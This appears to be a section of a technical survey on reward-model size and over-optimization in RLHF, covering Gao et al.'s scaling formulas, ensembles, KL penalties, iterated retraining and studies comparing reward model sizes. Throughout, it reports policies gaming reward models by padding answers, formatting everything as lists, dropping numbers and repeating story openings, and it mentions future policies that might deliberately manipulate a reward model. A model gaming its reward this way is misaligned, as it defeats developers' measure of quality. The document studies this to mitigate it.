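$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

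The first is for best-of-n and the second is for reinforcement learning, and each has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization then lowers it.

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{with a gain of } \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

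For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \text{with a gain of } \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

As an invented example for best-of-n, let $\alpha$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.2. Quality peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25, and the gain falls to zero at $d = 5$. If a larger reward model halves $\beta$ to 0.1, the peak moves to $d = 5$ and the peak gain doubles to 2.5.

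Reaching the new peak would be impractical, however, because it corresponds to choosing from about 200 billion answers per prompt, compared with about 1,400 for the first peak. A developer who stopped at 1,400 would still benefit from the larger reward model, with a gain of 1.88 instead of 1.25.

The reinforcement learning curve is even more sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha$ at 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises the gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

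Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there.

Values of $d$ aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement or do the same damage. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead of against $d$.

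### What changes with the reward model's size

As the proxies got larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In best-of-n, $\alpha$ also changed smoothly with size, but in reinforcement learning a single $\alpha$ worked for every proxy, so $\beta$ accounted for all the differences between them. Larger proxies therefore allowed more training before quality fell, and quality peaked higher.

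Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error, one of which is random noise. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus noise, and quality and noise vary by the same amount. If an answer scores 2 points above average, its true quality is then expected to be only 1 point above average. This noise slows the improvement, which affects $\alpha$, but can't make quality fall as the score rises.

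Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the answers become less like the training data, as they do with padding. The researchers think these errors account for most of $\beta$, so they take its decline as a sign that larger reward models handle unfamiliar answers better. NVIDIA gave the same reason for choosing a 72B reward model.

Coste and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with open models, using a 7B gold model and proxies of 7M, 44M and 1.3B. Over-optimization in best-of-n was hard to see at first, so they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people, which made the over-optimization easier to see.

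A reward model's loss on held-out pairs does not reliably predict how well it will withstand optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss were equally robust, whatever their size. But Coste and colleagues trained five 44M reward models that differed only in their random seed, and the one with the highest loss avoided over-optimization while others with lower losses did not.

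All these results measure how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, but not how far the larger one departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for future policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and their own policies were too weak to do this.

### Does a larger policy exploit a small reward model sooner?

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy exploited a small reward model's errors about as much as a smaller policy did. They optimized 1.2B and 6B policies against the same 12M proxy. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. Results with a 3B proxy were similar.

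One tentative explanation treats the formula behind DPO as a way of updating a belief on new evidence. The starting policy is the initial belief about what people would write, and the reward is the evidence. A larger policy is a more accurate initial belief, but the evidence is the same, so the larger policy optimizes the reward no harder than a smaller one does.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Over the same number of PPO steps, the 6B policy moved less far from its starting point in KL divergence than the 1.2B policy did.

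But the formula alone doesn't determine where quality peaks, which also depends on how often the starting policy writes answers that the reward model overrates. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 was overrated. If a larger policy wrote such an answer only once in 10,000, best-of-n would need about ten times as many answers to be equally likely to find one, and quality would peak later. Quality would peak earlier if the larger policy wrote them more than once in 1,000. The two policies in the experiment may have produced overrated answers at similar rates, and other policies might not.

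The evidence is also thin, since the 2022 experiment tested only two policy sizes. Its gold model was no larger than the bigger policy, so it may have missed some of that policy's more convincing mistakes. Coste and colleagues cite earlier work outside language modelling in which high-capacity policies exploited a flawed reward and low-capacity ones did not. In 2026, Raychev and colleagues found that the largest policy peaked earliest in one setting, where the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The 2022 result therefore doesn't show that policy size is unimportant in general.

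### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training when quality peaks, which can preserve a large gain. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, a 4B policy trained with a 4B judge that had learned to assess stories reached a quality rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the ordinary version of the judge, which lacked that training, was at 542 by then, so the trained judge was more useful only if training stopped in time.

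Developers can't tell when to stop training from the reward model's own score, because it is still rising. They need people or another model to check the policy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues note in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, using one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

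A model used to check for over-optimization may share the reward model's errors if the two are similar. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two evaluators: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, and a prompted PaLM 2 model without access to that data. The PaLM 2 evaluator detected more over-optimization.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons.

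Early stopping prevents the decline but doesn't raise the peak, so a small reward model still allows less improvement than a larger one would.

### Penalizing distance

Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalties with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B proxy. At any KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle closer to where it started, so it affected quality much as stopping early would. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

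A penalty can also block useful changes, since it penalizes good and bad changes alike. With a single 44M reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty constant of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimization. That is ten times the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and it made the final policy considerably worse than a smaller penalty did.

Raychev and colleagues tried five values of the corresponding constant in online DPO, from 0.1 down to 0.002. The weakest constraint, 0.002, gave the best policy, with a peak rating of 1,122, compared with about 378 for the strongest. These runs lasted only about 260 steps, so a weakly constrained policy might have declined with more training. But the result shows that a strong penalty can harm a policy more than the over-optimization it is meant to prevent.

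### Several small reward models or one large one?

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. A policy then has to find answers that fool most or all of them. Such a group is called an ensemble, and Coste and colleagues built theirs from five models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the average
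- the lowest score
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, which is a constant times the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models give the plain moon answer scores of 1.2, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.2, and the padded version 1.6, 1.5, 1.7, 0.2 and 1.5. Only the fourth model scores the padded answer lower. The padded answer still wins on average score, 1.3 to 1.2, but loses on lowest score, 0.2 to 1.1. With a constant of 0.5, the disagreement penalty lowers the padded answer's average to 1.15 and leaves the plain one's at 1.2, so the plain answer wins under that rule too.

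The last two combinations make sense only if the reward models share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't ensure. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

With 44M reward models, all three ways of combining scores improved the final best-of-n result by about 30% over a single model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented over-optimization in best-of-n, but plain averaging did not when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty each reduced over-optimization, and adding a KL penalty of only 0.01 stopped it. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

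Coste and colleagues also repeated the test with an ensemble of larger reward models, each 1.3B, nearly as large as the 1.4B policy. Answers optimized against this ensemble with the disagreement penalty beat answers optimized against a single 1.3B reward model in 74% of comparisons under best-of-n and 63% under PPO.

They argued that building an ensemble takes fewer resources than scaling up, because a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained backbone, while an ensemble only needs several rounds of fine-tuning. This argument is weaker for developers who can download open models in many sizes. Five 1.3B reward models have 6.5B parameters in total, so scoring with them takes about as much memory and computation as scoring with one 6.5B model. The experiment compared each ensemble with single models the same size as its members, so it doesn't show whether one large model would have used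 the same resources better.

### Errors that every member shares

Five copies of a small model contain no more knowledge than one. In the Seattle example, the policies trained with cautious ensembles avoided the endless repetition, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city centre, when it is about 14 miles away.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google studied how much the reward models in an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. The 3B models had very similar accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

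The reward models disagreed much more about optimized answers, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. At every size, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. This suggests that preference data only partly determines how a reward model scores answers, and that the rest depends on the backbone.

The researchers therefore compared ensembles whose members came from the same pretraining run with ensembles whose members came from different runs. For the 3B models, the table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best-of-n summary higher than an ordinary summary from the fine-tuned policy.

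| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Under PPO, the larger model's score sometimes fell as training continued. This was most common with single reward models. With ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs, it happened only when the members were the smallest size, 220M parameters.

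Policies could still exploit these ensembles. With 770M reward models, a policy trained to be helpful started writing about half its answers as lists, a format found in only 8% of the answers in the preference data. Another policy's summaries doubled in length. A third, trained for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. In each case, all five reward models in the ensemble gave the change higher scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

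Most developers can't afford to pretrain five models from scratch. Building the ensemble from different companies' models might give similar variety, since backbones from different families favour different answers, but these experiments didn't test that.

Some ensembles use fewer resources by sharing most parameters among their members. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimization* (2024), a single 1.3B backbone with three scalar heads did about as well as three separate reward models, while adding only a few thousand parameters. But the gold model was a 6.7B model from the same family, so it may have failed to detect some errors that the whole family shares. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other options, including members that differ only in their LoRA matrices, which one comparison found more effective than separate heads. Another option is to average the parameters of several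 reward models into one, so that scoring takes no more compute than with a single model.

### Retraining on the policy's new answers

Developers can also keep retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, as Anthropic did in 2022. If the policy has begun to pad its answers, labelers will see padded answers and can rate them lower.

Gao and colleagues worked out how much this might help under reinforcement learning. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is

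$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gain. The benefit is greater for small reward models, because they have a larger $\beta$. Each round adds less than the one before, since going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. Retraining does not reduce the random noise that keeps $\alpha$ low.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410M-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70M and 160M, and a 7B gold reward model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but for most versions of the method the gains became smaller after the third. Every version still over-optimized slightly after the fourth.

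Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, such as training on only the latest comparisons or on a fixed-size sample. With this approach, each round takes more compute than the last, since the fourth reward model trains on four times as much data as the first.

The starting policy for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy was safest, although it threw away earlier progress. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, or from a blend of it and an earlier one, the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimization, even though the reward model had improved.

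## Does a larger reward model train a better policy?

A larger reward model usually trains a better policy, but the policy tends to improve by less than the reward model does. In experiments that compare reward models of different sizes, the larger ones mostly help with reasoning tasks and make policies less likely to pad their answers. But many of the gains are only a point or two, and sometimes a smaller reward model has produced the better policy. Benchmark accuracy isn't enough to choose a reward model, because training depends on how the reward model scores the answers of the particular policy being trained.

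To isolate the effect of size, researchers keep the policy, the prompts and the preference data the same and change only the reward model. They test the trained policies on tasks that the reward model did not score. Each size needs its own reinforcement learning run, so most studies compare only a few sizes.

### Two experiments from 2024

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Tulu 2 13B, a chat model from Ai2, against reward models of 13B and 70B. They trained two reward models of each size, one on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 machine-labeled pairs, and one on a mixture of six datasets. In the table, the best-of-n column shows how many points the policy gained when the reward model only picked the best of the policy's answers. The last three columns show the policy's scores after PPO training.

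| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-n gain | School mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

Trained on UltraFeedback, the larger reward model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-n but raised the trained policy's average score by only 0.6 points. Most of that improvement was in mathematics. With the mixture, mathematics scores hardly changed, and the benefit appeared on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a language model prefers the policy's answers to a reference model's. The 13B reward model trained on the mixture had the highest RewardBench score but produced the policy with the lowest average.

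*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared scalar reward models with 9B and 32B parameters, trained on the same data. The policy was a fine-tuned version of Zhipu AI's GLM4-9B. The table shows its scores before and after PPO with four answers per prompt.

| Test | Before training | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
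| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

With the 32B reward model, the policy scored higher on all four reasoning tests and slightly lower on general knowledge, which depends mostly on what a policy learned in pretraining. With 16 answers per prompt, the 32B model's lead in average score shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6. GRPO gave similar results, with leads of 1.6 and 0.8 points.

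Generating more answers can therefore make up for some of the disadvantage of a small reward model, but it takes a lot of computation. Under GRPO, the 9B reward model with 16 answers per prompt reached an average of 53.1, while the 32B one with four answers reached 53.6. Generating an answer token and training on it takes a 9B policy about 72 billion operations. Scoring the token takes another 18 billion with the 9B reward model or 64 billion with the 32B one. If the answers are equally long, the setup with the smaller reward model needs about 2.6 times as much computation in total and still does slightly worse.

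On AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language chat, the smaller reward model had a clear advantage. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the human preference labels, though they didn't test this. The pattern resembles the WorldPM results, in which size helped more with objective judgements than with subjective ones.

When Hou and colleagues trained larger policies with the 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B policy. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200B parameters, so the drop probably isn't just due to the reward model being smaller than the policy. Larger policies may have less to gain because they start with higher scores. Hou and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the reward models, which could limit a strong policy more than a weak one.

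In both studies, best-of-n improved much more than the trained policy did. Reinforcement learning has to turn the scores into many small changes to the policy's parameters, and this process can lose the gains from a better reward model.

### NVIDIA's comparison from 7B to 72B

For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA built scalar reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Their RewardBench scores rose with size, from 91.98 at 7B to 93.22 at 14B, 93.56 at 32B and 95.15 at 72B. NVIDIA then used each one to train the same policy, its earlier 7B reasoning model AceReason-Nemotron.

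The 72B reward model produced the best policy on ArenaHard with style control, a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. The policy trained with the 7B reward model looked much better without this adjustment. Its answers grew longer as its reward rose, while those of the policy trained with the 72B model stayed about the same length. The 7B reward model had apparently trained the policy to write longer answers, which also tend to raise an ordinary ArenaHard score.

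The policy trained with the 72B reward model was also about 3% more accurate on AIME25, a set of 2025 mathematics competition problems, than the one trained with the 7B model. On code, the reward model's size changed the results by less than 1%. NVIDIA's recipe leaves out prompts about mathematics and competitive programming at this stage, so the mathematics gain was probably indirect. NVIDIA reports that RLHF makes its policies' reasoning less repetitive and wordy, and a reward model that favours longer responses could weaken this effect.

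Training with the 7B reward model was also less stable. NVIDIA tried three versions of the training procedure, all with a small KL penalty, and kept the best checkpoint from before each run collapsed.

| Procedure with the 7B reward model | Best step | ArenaHard | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token counts equally | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Every answer counts equally | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
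| Every answer counts equally, and extreme rewards are reduced | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

When every token counts equally, a long answer has more influence on the update than a short one, so giving every answer the same weight helps stop the policy's answers from getting longer. To reduce extreme rewards, NVIDIA first expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below its group's average. It then applied tanh, which keeps the result between -1 and 1. A score two standard deviations above the average becomes 0.96, and one standard deviation above becomes 0.76. The higher-scoring answer then has about 1.3 times as much influence as the other, instead of twice as much.

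Reducing extreme rewards let training run for another 400 steps. These steps raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points but lowered the style-controlled score by 0.8, so most of the gain probably came from style.

NVIDIA needed none of these measures with the 72B reward model. Its 8B policy scored 91.0 on ArenaHard when trained without them and 90.0 when trained with them. This was a different and much stronger policy than AceReason-Nemotron, which may explain some of the extra stability. Still, if a developer uses a small reward model to save memory, failed runs and extra tuning may offset some of the benefit.

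### Story writing with judges of five sizes

Raychev and colleagues tested generative reward models with 0.6B to 14B parameters and policies with 0.6B to 8B, all from the Qwen3 family. They used online DPO to train the policies to write short stories. They also trained two versions of each reward model. One was trained with supervised fine-tuning to answer "A" or "B" directly, and the other was trained with GRPO and wrote out its reasoning before answering.

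A separate 32B judge, the gold judge, measured quality by comparing stories from different points in training. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. All the ratings in this part come from one large set of comparisons, so they are on a different scale from the 803 and 501 quoted earlier for the 4B policy.

The table shows the highest rating that a 4B policy reached with each of the three largest judges.

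| Judge | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,488 | about 1,353 |
| 8B | 1,549 | 1,507 |
| 14B | 1,719 | 1,451 |

When judges answered directly, larger judges trained better policies, even when the judge was more than three times the policy's size. The best policy trained with the 14B judge scored 231 points above the best one trained with the 4B judge, which means it would win about 79% of comparisons. When judges reasoned first, the 8B judge produced a slightly better policy than the 14B judge, with a lead of 56 points, or about 58% of comparisons. Each setting had only one training run, so this reversal could be chance.

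Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of policy and judge, using the average of each run's five best ratings, which is less sensitive to a single lucky result. With direct judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. The formula has six adjustable numbers for 16 runs, so it summarizes these results but may not predict others.

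If the pattern holds, using a larger reward model is an attractive way to improve a policy. Doubling the reward model's size gave about three-quarters of the benefit of doubling the policy's size, without making the finished policy more expensive to run.

With reasoning judges, doubling the judge's size added 116 points and doubling the policy's size added 119. The best way to divide parameters between the policy and the judge also depended on the type of judge. With direct judges, an 8B policy with a 4B judge scored 1,645, compared with 1,513 for a 4B policy with an 8B judge. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy with the 8B judge did better, scoring 1,488 compared with 1,402.

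### More accurate judges, weaker policies

At every size, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did on a fixed set of story pairs. But in seven of the eight settings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak. A positive lead in the table means the direct judge's policy did better.

| Policy | Judge | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
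|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | -35 | -134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | -32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | -67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero. They cover only the uncertainty in the gold judge's comparisons, and variation between training runs could make them wider.

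Further training can also make a judge more accurate without improving the policy it trains. The researchers saved a 4B reasoning judge at seven points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 judge produced a better policy than the step-300 judge.

By the end of training, the reasoning judges' policies had also fallen further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the direct judges' policies. Larger policies peaked earlier under a 4B reasoning judge. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 steps, the 4B policy around step 320, and the 8B policy around step 130. The 8B policy still had the highest peak of the four. Larger policies may peak earlier because they find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and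 colleagues didn't establish the cause.

Several factors could partly explain how a more accurate judge produces a worse policy. In online DPO, some pairs of stories change the policy much more than others, so two judges that are wrong equally often can have very different effects if one makes its mistakes on the influential pairs. Judges also affect which pairs the policy trains on, because pairs with conflicting verdicts are dropped. Finally, the fixed test contains stories by people, but during training the judge has to compare stories by a changing policy.

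The two kinds of judge differed in their training as well as in whether they reasoned, and the researchers didn't separate the two effects, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful.

### Can the story ratings be trusted?

The gold judge learned from votes on Reddit stories, and no person rated the policies' stories. It also answers directly and belongs to the Qwen3 family, like the direct judges it favoured. All the smaller judges learned from its labels. A larger judge may copy those labels more closely, quirks included, so part of the benefit of size could come from training policies to score well with this particular gold judge.

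Raychev and colleagues checked the comparison between direct and reasoning judges with a different model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct. It compared the policies' best stories on 40 prompts for each of two judge sizes, 4B and 14B. The direct judges' policies won 42 of the 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show which policies are better. The gold judge's ratings imply about 60 wins, so the difference seems much smaller, if there is any, when measured by the 235B model's choices.

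A policy could also get high ratings for repetitive writing. When the policy and the direct judge both had 4B parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. A judge given only two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others begin the same way.

The check with the 235B model compared the two kinds of judge, not judges of different sizes, so the finding that larger judges train better policies depends only on the gold judge. That finding is useful because the study covers many combinations of sizes, but it needs confirmation from human readers or a judge from another family.

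### Other tests of judge size

In three smaller experiments, larger judges also helped, though by varying amounts. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trained a 7B policy that can process images, using Qwen2.5 judges to assess its open-ended answers. On one test, the policy scored 69.1 before training, 80.1 after training with a 7B judge, 85.9 with a 14B judge and 88.0 with a 32B judge. The gain from 7B to 14B was more than twice the gain from 14B to 32B. The paper found that even larger judges helped further, and it used a 72B judge in its main experiments.

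In *RANGER* (2026), a language model rewards an agent for finding relevant information in a network of linked facts. An agent trained with an 8B reward model did worse than the paper's baseline. A 24B model gave much better results, but a 128B model added very little further improvement. The 8B model gave the highest rewards and the 128B model the lowest. *RANGER* suggests that small models may overrate what the agent finds, and that the agent could learn to exploit this error.

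How a judge scores texts can matter more than its size. *ACE-RL* (2025) trained a 1.5B policy to write long texts. In one version, the judge assessed each text as a whole. In the other, it checked the text against specific constraints taken from the request. The table shows the policy's WritingBench score, which was 44.6 before training.

| Judge | Assesses the whole text | Checks constraints |
|---|---|---|
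| Qwen3 4B | 59.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.3 | 75.7 |

Doubling the judge's size from 4B to 8B added 1.7 points when it assessed whole texts and 4.4 when it checked constraints. Switching from whole-text assessment to constraint checking added 11.7 points with the 4B judge and 14.4 with the 8B one. A 4B policy that checked its own texts against constraints scored 81.8, while one trained by an 8B judge that assessed whole texts scored 79.7. A developer with a small judge may therefore gain more from improving the judge's instructions than from switching to a larger judge.

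### Why benchmark accuracy isn't enough

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) used a range of reward models to improve Llama 3 8B Instruct. More accurate reward models tended to give better results, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

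Newer results are similar. NVIDIA found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the one with the highest score didn't always produce the best policy. NVIDIA suspected that differences between scores above 90 mean little and that how well a reward model resists exploitation matters more. *RewardBench 2* also found that some top-scoring reward models did badly in PPO because they came from a different checkpoint than the policy.

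One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy ignores the distances between scores, which reinforcement learning uses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show how much these distances can matter. Their central quantity is the reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores for the answers that a policy is likely to write:

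$$\text{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy generates independently for prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the variance is close to zero.

Suppose a policy writes one of four answers to the moon prompt, each with a probability of 25%. Two invented reward models rank them in the same, correct order:

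| Answer | Wide model's score | Distance from average | Narrow model's score | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.6 | +0.8 | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| Second | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.81 | +0.01 |
| Third | 0.5 | -0.3 | 0.79 | -0.01 |
| Worst | 0.2 | -0.6 | 0.77 | -0.03 |

Both models are 100% accurate, and both give an average score of 0.8. But the reward variance is 0.275 for the wide model and 0.0005 for the narrow one.

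In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the policy has one adjustable number for each answer, and a higher number makes the answer more likely. The slope of the average reward with respect to that number is

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. For the best answer, this is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 with the wide model and 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 with the narrow one. If each number changes by exactly its slope, one update raises the probability of the best answer from 25% to 30.3% with the wide model, but only to 25.2% with the narrow model. The narrow model points the policy in the right direction but moves it very slowly.

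Razin and colleagues prove a related result for language models in general. They show that the minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is proportional to the reward variance to the power of -1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum becomes ten times longer. The limit applies to improvements in true quality as well as in the reward model's score. The proof assumes exact gradients and extremely small updates, whereas real training estimates the gradients from a sample of answers.

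A developer could speed up training with the narrow model by multiplying all its scores by a constant. To rule out this effect, the researchers first put all their reward models on a common scale. Even then, a reward model can have low variance for a particular policy. For example, it might use most of its range to separate good answers from gibberish, and give almost the same score to all the sensible answers the policy writes.

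### What happens when training normalizes the scores

GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of the difference between the two invented models. The standard deviation is 0.52 for the wide model and 0.022 for the narrow one. After the division, the best answer gets a normalized score of 1.5 from the wide model and 1.3 from the narrow one, so the narrow model moves the policy about as fast as the wide one.

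But normalizing also magnifies errors. Suppose each score contains a random error of about 0.05. This hardly affects the wide model, whose scores are much further apart. In the narrow model, about five-sixths of the total variance would be random error, and the best answer could easily score below the worst. Dividing by a small standard deviation turns these random differences into full-sized updates. So a low-variance reward model that slows training without normalization can make training noisy with it.

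*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the random error in GRPO's updates. This limit doubles when the reward variance halves, all else equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect by not dividing by the rewards' standard deviation. The change improved the quality and variety of the policy's answers when the scores came from a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were free of noise.

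Many of the experiments on reward model size, including those by Hou and colleagues and by NVIDIA, normalized the scores within each group, so low reward variance would mainly make their training noisier. Low variance can't explain the story-writing results in the same way, because DPO uses only the judge's choice between two stories, not how much better one is.

### A perfect reward model that trains slowly

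To test their theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B policy and treated the scores of an existing "gold" reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality. They trained five proxy reward models, varying how many of the preference pairs came from the policy's own answers. They also made a flattened copy of the gold reward model that ranked all answers correctly but gave them scores that were closer together. The table shows some of these reward models before policy training, with accuracy in percent.

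| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold, flattened | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The policy algorithm was RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. Training on the flattened gold model improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the gold scores directly.

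After one pass, the rise in true quality correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's answers at -0.28. Averaging the variance with the accuracy on both kinds of answer predicted the rise better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the perfectly accurate but flattened one helps make accuracy look like a worse predictor than it normally would.

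Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the proxies, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall through over-optimization. The proxies trained only on other models' answers did poorly despite scoring well on those answers, which suggests that a benchmark built from such answers can favour the wrong reward model.

All five proxies were built from the same 2.8B model, so this experiment doesn't show how size affects reward variance. A larger reward model might give different scores to answers that a small one scores alike, which would raise the variance. But a small reward model could also produce high variance by relying heavily on length, which is a poor measure of quality.

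### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model scores simple explanations of the moon landing differently from technical ones but gives all simple explanations nearly the same score. A policy that writes both kinds can learn from these scores, but one that already writes only simple explanations can learn little from them.

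Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward models had 2B to 8B parameters and RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that improved true quality the most varied by policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate one.

High reward variance didn't guarantee a better policy either. Of the four reward models, the least accurate on RewardBench was a 2B model built from Gemma, yet it had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it raised the policies' reward scores more than training with any other, but their true quality didn't rise to match. The largest reward model, at 8B, scored 74.5 on RewardBench, well below the 3B model at 90.9 and the other 2B model at 88.4.

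## Can a smaller model judge a larger one?

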